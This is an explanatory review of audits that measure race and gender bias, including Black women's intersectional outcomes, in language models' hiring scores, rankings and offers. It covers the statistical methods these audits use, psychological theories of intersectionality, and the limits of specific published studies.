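An auditor who tests 42 prompts at the usual 5% level has an 88% chance of at least one false positive if no real effects exist and the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.12%. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, rather than the chance of any false positive. Correcting the table above for six tests would widen its margins by about a third, and all five interactions that exceeded their margins would still do so. Clustering by name threatens these five results more than multiple testing does.

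*AgentFairBench* applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to one main test per combination and treats everything else as descriptive. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit, labels its tests of race-gender interaction exploratory for a similar reason. It also compares Black, Hispanic and white candidates at once, so a significant result shows only that the gender gap differs between at least two of these groups. The group averages are needed to tell whether the difference involves Black women.

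Correction guards against seeing effects that are not there, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of equal treatment. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, points out that such results often mean only that the test was too weak to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher first declares the smallest gap that would matter and then has to show that the true gap is smaller. In the common version, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the declared limits.

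For the described lawyer, the 90% interval for the additive interaction runs from a shortfall of about $1,850 to one of about $70, again ignoring clustering. An auditor who had decided beforehand that only interactions larger than $2,000 matter could call this one negligible. With a limit of $1,000, the auditor couldn't tell whether the interaction matters. Auditors have to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

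Researchers can also check an audit by planting a disparity in its data and seeing whether the analysis detects it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* planted a gap of 0.50 places in the triage rankings and estimated it at 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.22, included zero. The analysis reliably recovered only gaps of at least 0.25 places, while the largest rank gap in the study being re-examined was 0.067. An audit like this can rule out a large bias in rankings, but finding nothing is little evidence against a bias of the size in dispute.

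An interaction between race and gender is harder to detect than a gap between two groups because its estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two. With groups of equal size, its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of a comparison between two of them and twice that of the overall race gap. An audit therefore needs about four times as many cases to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall race gap.

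### What psychologists predict

Psychologists disagree about what to expect for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Ball, Steffens and Niedlich (2022), in *Racism in Europe*, set out the main theories and compared them with hiring experiments. Each implies a different pattern in an audit:

| Theory | Black women | Black men | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double jeopardy | Suffer both penalties and come last | Suffer the race penalty only | About zero |
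| Subordinate male target | Face a smaller race penalty than men | Are the main target of racism | Positive |
| Ethnic prominence | Fare about as badly as Black men | Fare about as badly as Black women | Positive, if white women trail white men |
| Intersectional invisibility | Escape some prejudice but are easily overlooked | Face the prejudice aimed at a typical Black person | Positive or negative |
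| Gendered race prototypes | Do relatively well in jobs seen as masculine | Lose any advantage in jobs seen as feminine | Depends on the job |

The double jeopardy theory holds that racism and sexism add up. Some writers use the term for any case where Black women come last, but strict addition means zero interaction between race and gender. Social dominance theory traces group conflict to competition between men, so its subordinate male target hypothesis predicts that men of the subordinate group bear most of the hostility. The ethnic prominence hypothesis holds that people notice ethnicity more than gender, so gender makes little difference within a minority group.

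Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach's theory of intersectional invisibility is based on prototypes, the examples that first come to mind for a category. If people picture a man when they think of a Black person, and a white woman when they think of a woman, Black women match neither prototype. In an experiment by Sesko and Biernat, described in *Capturing experienced invisibility among people with multiple stigmatized identities*, white participants confused Black women's faces and statements more often than those of Black men, white women or white men. This kind of invisibility is a disadvantage for anyone who needs to be noticed. But *Black women diversity leaders' perceptions of organizational inclusivity in college sports* cites research on Black women in senior posts who felt that being atypical had reduced the effects of race and gender.

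*On intersectionality*, an experiment in which people rated social roles, gives this theory some support. The ratings of white men, Black men and white women matched the sum of the separate race and gender effects. The ratings of Black women did not differ from those of people whose race and gender were unspecified.

The theory of gendered race prototypes starts from evidence that people see Black people as more masculine than white people, and Asian people as more feminine. As Ball and colleagues explain, employers tend to think women are unsuited to leadership because they associate leadership with dominance, but they may apply this judgment less to Black women. Being seen as more masculine could count against Black women in work that employers associate with femininity.

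The evidence on people does not clearly favour any of these. Ball and colleagues found that only two of five European experiments clearly fitted the subordinate male target hypothesis. In one of them, Danish employers called back men with Middle Eastern names less often than women with such names. But in a Spanish experiment, employers hiring for more skilled jobs discriminated against Latina women and not Latino men. Ball and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the job and on the stereotypes attached to each group.

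No single theory fits the Stanford results either. Double jeopardy is consistent with the results for the described lawyer, where Black women's names came last and the interaction was close to zero. The positive interactions for the bicycle and the car fit the subordinate male target hypothesis, but that hypothesis cannot explain why Black men's names received the highest offers for the house. It is also unclear whether the theories should apply to language models. Some of them concern human attention, and a model that must name a price for a single seller cannot overlook her. However, the model could have learned from the writing of people who took less notice of Black women, and it could overlook a candidate when choosing among many.

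### The objection to interaction terms

Some scholars object to measuring intersectionality this way. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on intersectionality in AI fairness and found that most reduced the idea to comparing results across subgroups. Nearly all the papers dealt with the complexity of overlapping categories, but only 53% discussed power. Ovalle and colleagues share other scholars' worry that a "two-by-two analysis of gender by race" replaces the study of how institutions produce inequality. On this view, an audit that finds a lower offer for Tamika Washington leaves out who built the model, who profits from it and why its training text looks as it does.

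*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) warns against treating identity as a set of variables to add or multiply, because gender may be impossible to understand apart from race. The additive prediction takes the difference between white women and white men as the effect of being a woman, and applies it to Black women. If being a woman means something different for Black women, that difference is not a general effect of gender, and the prediction rests on white women's experience. Crenshaw made much the same criticism of the courts.

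Wang and colleagues found that, even as a purely statistical question, whether race and gender alone predict Black women's outcomes depends on the outcome. Using US census data, they trained models on Black men and white women and tested them on Black women. Adding Black women to the training data improved predictions of long commutes but hardly improved predictions of public health insurance coverage. They stress that such patterns in data do not reveal how society is organized.

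Defenders of the calculation reply that it answers a narrower question. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* distinguishes interaction in the theory, where systems of oppression shape each other, from interaction in a regression, which is a departure from a predicted average. Rahul and colleagues likewise call the additive test a working definition, though they base it on Crenshaw's remark that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup comparisons outright, but they ask researchers to put them in social and historical context.

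An interaction of zero does not refute intersectionality or show that Black women are treated fairly. *Understanding unequal ageing*, which discusses inequality in health, argues that intersectionality is a framework for understanding differences and power, not a hypothesis that a missing interaction could disprove. Large gaps between groups can arise just from adding the separate effects of race and gender. GPT-4 offered Black women described as lawyers $7,345 less than white men, and that gap is the same size whether or not $960 of it is an interaction. A positive interaction does not show fair treatment either. The interaction for the bicycle is positive, but Black women still received about a quarter of what white men did.

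Researchers still have reason to calculate the interaction, because leaving it out of a regression assumes that it is zero. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* gives the example of a study by Schulman and colleagues, which tested whether doctors referred simulated patients for a heart procedure. Later analysts found that adding together the effects of race and sex, without an interaction, misrepresented the results.

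## Hiring audits that judge applicants one at a time

In one-at-a-time audits, the model scores, accepts or rejects each applicant without seeing the others. Five large audits have used this format to compare hiring decisions by race and gender. All of them included GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, and their results differ even for that model. Black women's names rarely came last and often did better than white men's.

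### Three early audits

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. The researchers kept the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two sexes, by changing the applicant's name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random so that it gave no hint of race. The names came from North Carolina voter records, with 20 full names per group.

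Each model read the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It then wrote a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and rated the applicant from 1 (definitely would not hire) to 5 (definitely would hire). Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women's names received moderately higher ratings than men's. Black, Hispanic and Asian names generally received higher ratings than white names, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

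Gaebler and colleagues later extended the audit to 11 models. In the supplemental material to the published version, they converted the ratings into hiring decisions by assuming that everyone rated above a cutoff would be hired. The gaps were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cutoffs. Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable answer in about a quarter of cases and failed more often for women and for Black and Asian applicants, so its averages are less reliable than the other models'.

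The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 favoured minority teachers because the Texas district is racially diverse. When they substituted a mostly white district in West Virginia, the model still favoured women and minority applicants. It also did so when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview, or told it to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. However, all these tests involved teaching jobs, and two-thirds of the real applicants were women, so the advantage for women's names might not extend to jobs that mostly men do.

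Gaebler and colleagues created applications for Black women but reported the race and gender gaps only separately. The gaps favoured Black applicants and women, so Black women probably received higher ratings than white men. Whether they were rated higher or lower than Black men or white women is unknown.

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, tested GPT-3.5 on ten occupations, from cashier to chief executive, with one résumé for each. They used 32 full names, four for each sex in each of the same four racial groups, chosen so that people would be about equally likely to take them for working-class or middle-class. They asked the model to rate the résumé overall, the likelihood of inviting the person to an interview, and the likelihood of hiring them, each from 1 to 100. They ran every combination of occupation, name and question 50 times, for 48,000 scores.

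Armstrong and colleagues report a significant racial gap only on the rating prompt, where Black names scored 0.91 points below white names. The regression behind that figure adjusts for each racial group's share of the workers in an occupation, and this adjustment creates most of the gap. It subtracts 0.014 points for each percentage point of that share. White people make up an average of 73% of the workers in the ten occupations and Black people 14%, so the adjustment accounts for about 0.83 of the 0.91 points. The unadjusted scores differed by only about 0.1 points out of 100, which is much weaker evidence of a penalty than a 0.91-point gap would be.

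The interaction between race and gender was close to zero on all three prompts and never significant. Undoing the adjustment in the same way puts Black women's names within about 0.3 points of white men's on every prompt.

Armstrong and colleagues had also planned to use nameless résumés as a neutral baseline, with either "anonymous" or "anonymized" in place of the name. The two versions scored differently from each other and from the named résumés, with no clear pattern, so the researchers dropped the nameless résumés from the analysis. A model may treat a missing name as information about the applicant, so a nameless résumé does not necessarily show how the model would score an applicant if race and sex had no influence.

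The differences were larger when the team gave GPT-3.5 only a name and told it to write that person's résumé. White men's résumés had about 66 months of work experience on average, Black men's 59, Black women's 54 and white women's 50. The difference between white men and white women was significant, but each average is based on only 40 résumés. None of the résumés for Black names included an engineering job. These résumés show what the model associates with a name, but those associations may not affect how it scores a résumé that already states the person's experience.

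### Acceptance and rejection emails

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, Haozhe An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) told five models to write an email informing an applicant of the outcome of an application. They didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose whether to accept or reject the applicant. The prompt contained no résumé, only a first name and, in some versions, a job title and a short statement of how qualified the person was. The researchers used 300 first names, 50 for each of six groups, and collected more than two million emails. They trained a simple classifier to sort the emails into acceptances and rejections, and hid the names from it so that it could not introduce its own bias.

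These are the acceptance rates, in percent, for a set of seven job settings that all five models received:

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54.9 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 34.7 | 33.4 | 35.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
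| Llama-2 70B | 26.7 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 28.2 |

Black women's names had the highest acceptance rate of all six groups in three models. They had the lowest rate among the four Black and white groups only in Llama-2 13B, where they were 0.3 points below Black men's names. Hispanic men faced the clearest penalty. Their names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models in this table, although Haozhe An and colleagues describe their rates as uniformly the lowest. White women had the lowest rate in Mistral-7B, and Hispanic women had the lowest in Llama-2 70B.

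The differences look small partly because the averages include many easy decisions. Mistral-7B accepted about 98–99% of applicants whom the prompt called highly qualified and fewer than 1% of those it called not qualified, whatever the name. Names mattered much more when the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified". Across 41 job settings, the model accepted 52.8% of white men described this way, 51.2% of Black women, 48.6% of Black men and 42.9% of white women. The gap of nearly 10 points between white men and white women shrinks to 2.3 points in the overall average.

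The figures also show a large positive interaction between race and gender. Adding the separate race and gender gaps to the white men's rate predicts 48.6 + 42.9 − 52.8 = 38.7% for Black women, 12.5 points below their actual rate. With 50 names in each group, chance is unlikely to explain this difference. A woman's name greatly reduced the chance of acceptance for white applicants but slightly raised it for Black applicants, so a researcher who tested only white names would have expected Black women to do much worse than they did.

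Black women's names had the highest acceptance rate in all three models tested on the 41 settings when the prompt did not mention qualifications. But when the prompt called applicants somewhat qualified, Llama-2 13B accepted 33.1% of Black women but about 37% of white women and white men. So describing applicants' qualifications can turn an advantage into a disadvantage, even within one model and task. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, GPT-4's advice was often least favourable to Black women when the prompt gave no details.

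Results also varied by job. In Mistral-7B, Black women's advantage was statistically significant only for jobs that require no formal education or a certificate short of a degree. In Llama-2 7B, it was significant at every education level except a doctorate. For secretary jobs, GPT-3.5 accepted 28.3% of Black women and 21.5% of white men, in line with the stereotype that secretaries are women.

Haozhe An and colleagues left out résumés to isolate what the model associates with a name, and they concede that employers are unlikely to use a model in exactly this way. Their results are good evidence of such associations, but weaker evidence of how a model would judge a full application.

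### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of Black and white men and women. *PNAS Nexus* published a later version in 2025. The researchers took work histories, qualifications and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and combined them at random into about 361,000 invented résumés. They gave each one a random name and told GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100.

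Unlike most name audits, this one did not compare identical résumés, so a particular Black woman's résumé could be better or worse than a particular white man's. But with about 90,000 résumés in each group, such differences should average out. The researchers also adjusted for education, experience, the job and the applicant's state.

| Group | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with white men |
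|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Each score difference is highly statistically significant. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average advantage of 0.379 points corresponds to moving about one Black woman in 13 up by five points. The effect on hiring depends on the employer's cutoff. If employers hired everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would be hired, and the rate for Black women would be 1.7 percentage points higher than for comparable white men.

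If the separate race and gender gaps simply added up, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men (−0.303 + 0.223 = −0.080). They actually scored 0.379 points above white men, which gives an interaction of about +0.46. A Black name lowered men's scores by 0.30 points and raised women's by 0.16, so the average racial gap was only 0.07 points in favour of white names. An audit of race alone would have found only that small gap and missed that Black men had the lowest scores of the four groups.

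This pattern fits the subordinate male target hypothesis, which holds that racism falls mainly on men. The pattern was reversed in Kline and colleagues' experiment with large employers, where the racial penalty was larger among women.

The result held in jobs with high and low shares of women or Black workers, and when the researchers added a full job advertisement to the prompt. For applicants from California and New York, the advantage for women was larger and the penalty for Black men was smaller than for applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas. Jiafu An and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to each state's politics, but they call the evidence only suggestive because it covers five states.

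They also repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the résumés, and Black women's advantage over white men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of them. The result therefore does not depend on a few unusual résumés, but it could still depend on a few unusual names, because the same names recur in every subsample.

It is not entirely clear from the preprint whether the model scored the résumés strictly one at a time. In one passage, the researchers describe joining an instruction "with the resumes" and obtaining scores "in a single pass", which could mean that one prompt contained several résumés. In the methods section, they say they instructed the model to score each résumé. If a prompt did contain several, the model could have compared the applicants, and the gaps in scores might differ from those it would produce if it scored each résumé alone. The random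 assignment of names would still guard against differences in résumé quality.

For the journal version, the team added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B. Their summary on the economics site VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores and that most gave Black men lower scores than white men. It later describes the bias against Black men as consistent across all five, which is a stronger claim than "most" supports. Either way, the study is evidence against the idea that Black women's names always do worst, and it shows a model can favour women while penalising Black men.

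### Fourteen models and a possible reversal

The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues compared the most models. In its yes-or-no test, 14 models decided whether to offer applicants a phone interview. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date of a real posting, but didn't describe the work. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a Black name on one and a white name on the other.

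GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no detectable gap. The gaps for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correction for testing 14 models.

In most pairs, both profiles received the same answer. Only the discordant pairs, in which one profile received a "yes" and the other a "no", show which name the model favoured. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white name received a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black name did. The callback gap is (*b* − *c*) divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5, that is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%.

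McNemar's test asks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would produce. If the name made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a coin, equally likely to favour either name. The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5, it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. The formula applied to some of the other published counts gives:

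| Model | Only white name succeeded | Only Black name succeeded | Discordant pairs, share of all | Callback gap | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points, favours white names | 186 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 points, favours Black names | 143 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 points, favours Black names | 47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | Not significant | 3.0 |
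| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | Not significant | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | Not significant | 0.6 |

A model that shows no racial gap may still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two otherwise identical profiles in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5 did, but it favoured each race about equally often. The model may be reacting to particular names instead of to race, or its answers may vary slightly between runs.

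Because each job posting appeared in four pairs, Gao and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole postings, which left their conclusions unchanged.

The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, with gaps from 0.18 points in Gemma-4 31B to 5.80 in Claude 3 Haiku. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap.

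Gao and colleagues crossed race with gender, so they have decisions for Black women, but they published only the two overall gaps. Part of the missing result can still be worked out. If the four groups are equally large, then

average for Black women − average for white men = race gap + gender gap

where the race gap is Black minus white and the gender gap is women minus men. The interaction cancels out of this sum. The figures from Jiafu An and colleagues confirm it: −0.074 + 0.452 = 0.378, which matches the 0.379 they reported up to rounding.

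For GPT-3.5, the sum is −2.12 − 1.92, so Black women's names trailed white men's by about 4 points. They would also have come last of the four groups unless race and gender had a positive interaction of more than 3.8 points. In Claude 3 Haiku, Black women led white men by about 6 points, and in GPT-5.4-mini the two groups were level. These are estimates, because the race and gender tests used separate sets of profiles. Jiafu An and colleagues found that Black men were treated worse than white men, but we cannot tell from these estimates whether the newer models do the same. A model could favour Black names on average by giving Black women a large advantage and Black men a small penalty.

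### Whether newer models reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, which they tentatively attribute to changes in post-training. The evidence that later models rarely favour white names in this task is strong, because it covers 13 models from eight developers. The evidence about earlier models is much weaker, because GPT-3.5 is the only one from 2023. The other four audits also tested GPT-3.5 and did not find the same bias:

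| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Outcome | Black names compared with white | Women's names compared with men's | Black women compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | "Yes" to a phone interview | 2.1 points lower | 1.9 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Haozhe An and colleagues | Acceptance email | 0.4 points lower | 1.5 points higher | 1.1 points higher |
| Jiafu An and colleagues | Score out of 100 | 0.07 lower | 0.45 higher | 0.38 higher |
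| Armstrong and colleagues | Score out of 100, three prompts | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | Within 0.3 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating out of 5 | Higher | Higher | Not reported |

The figures for Haozhe An and colleagues are averages of the Black and white groups in their table, and chance could easily explain the racial difference.

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, which could explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues date their version to May 2023, while Armstrong and colleagues used one from November 2023 and Gaebler and colleagues one from January 2024. If the updates explain all of the disagreement, the bias disappeared or reversed within a single model in less than a year. No one has tested this by giving the different versions the same task.

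The difficulty of the decision may also affect the racial gap. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 said "yes" to 91% of candidates, so a name could change the outcome only for the few it was close to rejecting. Most of the later models accepted between 40% and 65%. In the emails that Haozhe An and colleagues collected from both of the smaller Llama-2 models, Black women did better than white men when the prompt did not mention qualifications, but worse when it called the applicants somewhat qualified or not qualified. If GPT-3.5 behaves similarly, a lenient test, in which names matter only for the weakest candidates, would make it look more biased towards white men than a test with a higher bar. This is only a hypothesis, since the breakdown by qualification does not cover GPT-3.5.

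Two of the audits also tested other models from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues included Claude 2, Claude Instant and Mistral 7B, and found that models generally rated Black names higher than white names. In the email audit, averaged over men and women, the acceptance rate for Black names was 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than for white names in Mistral-7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B, and 1.6 points lower in Llama-2 13B. Both tasks differ from Gao and colleagues' task, so these results do not refute the reversal, but they show that favouring white names was not a general trait of models from 2023.

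## Hiring audits that compare applicants with each other

In the side-by-side format, a model ranks several applicants or picks one of them, so the result depends on their order, however small the differences between them. Suppose a name adds a tenth of a point to a score out of 100. If the model judges applicants one at a time, hardly anyone's outcome changes. But if it compares eight equal résumés and applies the same bonus every time, the favoured name always comes first.

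Random variation weakens this effect. If the scores of two equal applicants each vary with standard deviation *s*, and one name adds *d* on average, that name wins with probability

Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation wins 53% of the time, and a bonus of a full standard deviation wins 76%. Names therefore matter most when applicants are nearly identical, as auditors deliberately make them. Real applicants usually differ more, so an audit can overstate how often a name decides a real competition.

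Selection also divides a fixed number of places among the groups. If a model starts to favour white women, every other group's share falls, even if the model judges the others exactly as before. A low share for Black women can therefore result from the model favouring another group.

An applicant's position in the list can also affect the result. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four recent models pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, with a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found that other models favoured the first applicant listed. Auditors usually shuffle the order so that no group benefits from its position on average, but this adds noise to the results.

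### Bloomberg's ranking test

In 2024 the Bloomberg reporters Yin, Alba and Nicoletti tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank job applicants. They used real job descriptions for a software engineer, a financial analyst, a human resources specialist and a retail manager. For each job, GPT-4 wrote eight nearly identical résumés with the same education, years of experience and last job title. The reporters gave each résumé a name from a different group: men or women with Black, white, Hispanic or Asian names. They drew on 100 names per group, shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank them, 1,000 times for each job. Lerner quotes this method and checks the published counts in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*.

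Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first for the software job in only 11% of tests, 36% less often than the most successful group. If names made no difference, each group would come first 12.5% of the time. That is 125 of 1,000 tests, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 10.5

Eleven percent is about 110 tests, or 1.4 standard deviations below 125. Chance alone produces a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With eight groups, at least one will often do this badly by luck.

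Lerner, who writes for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, tested whether all eight groups came first equally often. The differences were significant only for GPT-3.5, and only for the financial analyst and human resources specialist jobs. For software engineers, chance could explain the results from both models.

These figures are inconsistent. If 11% is 36% less than the most successful group's share, that group came first about 17% of the time. A share that large in 1,000 tests would have made the software result statistically significant. Either the two figures describe different sets of tests, or one of them is wrong.

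Lerner's headline claim that ChatGPT "isn't racist" goes too far. GPT-3.5 treated the groups unequally for two of the four jobs, and Bloomberg reported that Black names ranked first least often for the financial analyst job. Lerner also concedes that a larger sample might reveal smaller biases. An auditor would need about 3,700 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 12.5% to 11% for one group. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence either way on whether GPT disadvantaged Black women in software.

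### How an embedding model ranks résumés

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which can rank applicants without writing an answer. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Search systems use these models to find documents that match a query. The three models tested, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, are all based on Mistral-7B. Their developers trained them further to give matching texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

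Wilson and Caliskan treated a job description as the query and résumés as the documents:

1. They put a name at the top of a résumé, cut the text to about 1,300 words and word fragments, and ran it through the model. They took the vector from the model's last layer and scaled it to a length of 1.
2. They did the same with the job description, after adding an instruction to retrieve résumés that satisfy the requirements.
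3. They multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and added up the products. For vectors of length 1, this sum is the cosine similarity: 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. They repeated the calculation with ten wordings of the instruction and averaged the results.
5. They ranked the résumés by this average, selected the top 10% and tested whether the groups were equally represented among them.

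For résumé *r* and job description *d*, with *t* numbering the ten instructions, the score is

similarity(*r*, *d*) = (1/10) Σₜ **v**ᵣ · **v**_d,ₜ

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the job's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and a résumé's is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Changing the name might move the résumé's vector to about (0.78, 0.626), which raises the similarity to 0.969. With the same qualifications, the résumé would move from below a competitor at 0.965 to above it.

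Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and secondary school teachers. They paired 120 first names with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. This avoids the problem in the Stanford audit, where the surname changed with race. The main tests used 80 of the names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each résumé appeared with all 80 names, so the 20 teacher résumés became 1,600 applications, of which the top 160 were selected for each job.

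Before adding names, the researchers checked that the method could recognise relevant experience. Résumés from the right occupation scored higher than others, but only by an average of 0.044. Because this difference is so small, even a slight effect of a name can change who makes the top 10%.

### Black women compared with Black men and white women

Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests of each comparison. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest.

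These percentages are shares of tests, and a test counts the same whether the favoured group won a few extra places or nearly all of them. For example, Black men were favoured over Black women in 4 of 27 tests, or 14.8%. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the researchers' article for the Brookings Institution, blurs the distinction between tests and places when it says that Black men "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women. The figure does not show what share of the places Black men received.

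The comparisons between pairs of groups, converted to numbers of tests, are:

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Black women and white women | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Black men fared worst, losing to white men in every test. Black women usually did better than Black men but worse than white women. The study compared only groups that share a race or a sex, so it did not test Black women against white men.

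Black women's disadvantage relative to white women came mostly from one model, GritLM, which always favoured white women. If it did so in all nine occupations, it accounts for nine of the 13 tests that favoured white women. The other two models would then have favoured Black women in seven tests and white women in four.

Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the results support three hypotheses of intersectionality from the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau:

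- **Bias against a combined group is more than the sum of its parts.** The racial gap was much more consistent among men than among women, so a single race effect cannot describe both.
- **Racial bias resembles bias among men.** White names won 85.1% of the overall race tests, which is closer to their 100% among men than to their 48.1% among women.
- **Gender bias resembles bias among white people.** The overall gender tests looked more like the mixed results for white men and women than like the clear advantage of Black women over Black men.

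The evidence for the first hypothesis is only suggestive because the researchers counted significant tests instead of calculating an interaction from selection rates. A larger racial penalty among men again fits the subordinate male target hypothesis.

The gender results are also hard to reconcile. Men's names did better overall, yet women did better than men in most tests among Black applicants and slightly more often among white ones. The pools had different cutoffs for the top 10%, which could in principle produce this reversal, but Wilson and Caliskan do not explain it. The overall preference for men therefore does not reliably show how these models treat Black women.

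### When common names become rare

How often a name appears in a model's training text may affect the vector the model produces for it, regardless of race. Wilson and Caliskan therefore counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion words and word fragments. Mistral's training data is secret, so they used Dolma as a substitute.

For the main tests, they chose white names about 5.5 times as common in Dolma as the Black men's names, because the United States has about 5.5 times as many white people as Black people. They then repeated the race tests with 40 other white names that were about as common as the Black men's names. This reversed the result:

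| White names used | Tests favouring white names | Tests favouring Black names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 times as common | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| About equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Both methods are defensible, but they measure different things. The first resembles a real pool of applicants, in which white people tend to have names that appear more often in text. If a model favours common names, Black applicants lose places even if race is not the reason. The second comes closer to isolating race, because frequency cannot explain a gap between equally common names. So the 85.1% figure may describe what applicants would experience, but it is not good evidence that the models penalise Black names because of race.

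The names are also matched by frequency less closely than the description suggests. The counts for Kenya, Virginia, Hope and Grant include mentions of the country, the state and the ordinary words. In Wilson and Caliskan's published list, the median is about 500,000 occurrences for Black women's names and 1.8 million for Black men's, although they describe the two groups of names as about equally common. The median for the white women's names in the main tests is about 10 million, 20 times the median for Black women's names.

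If having a rare name is a disadvantage, that cannot explain why Black women's names did better than Black men's, because the women's names were rarer. It could explain some or all of white women's advantage over Black women. The researchers reran only the overall race tests with equally common names, so their results do not show how much of that advantage, if any, comes from rarity.

Shortening the résumés to just a name and job title also changed the results. White names were then favored in 62.9% of the race tests and Black names in 33.3%. Women's names were favored in a third of the gender tests, up from a ninth with the longer résumés. Names had more influence when there was less other text, but not always in the same direction.

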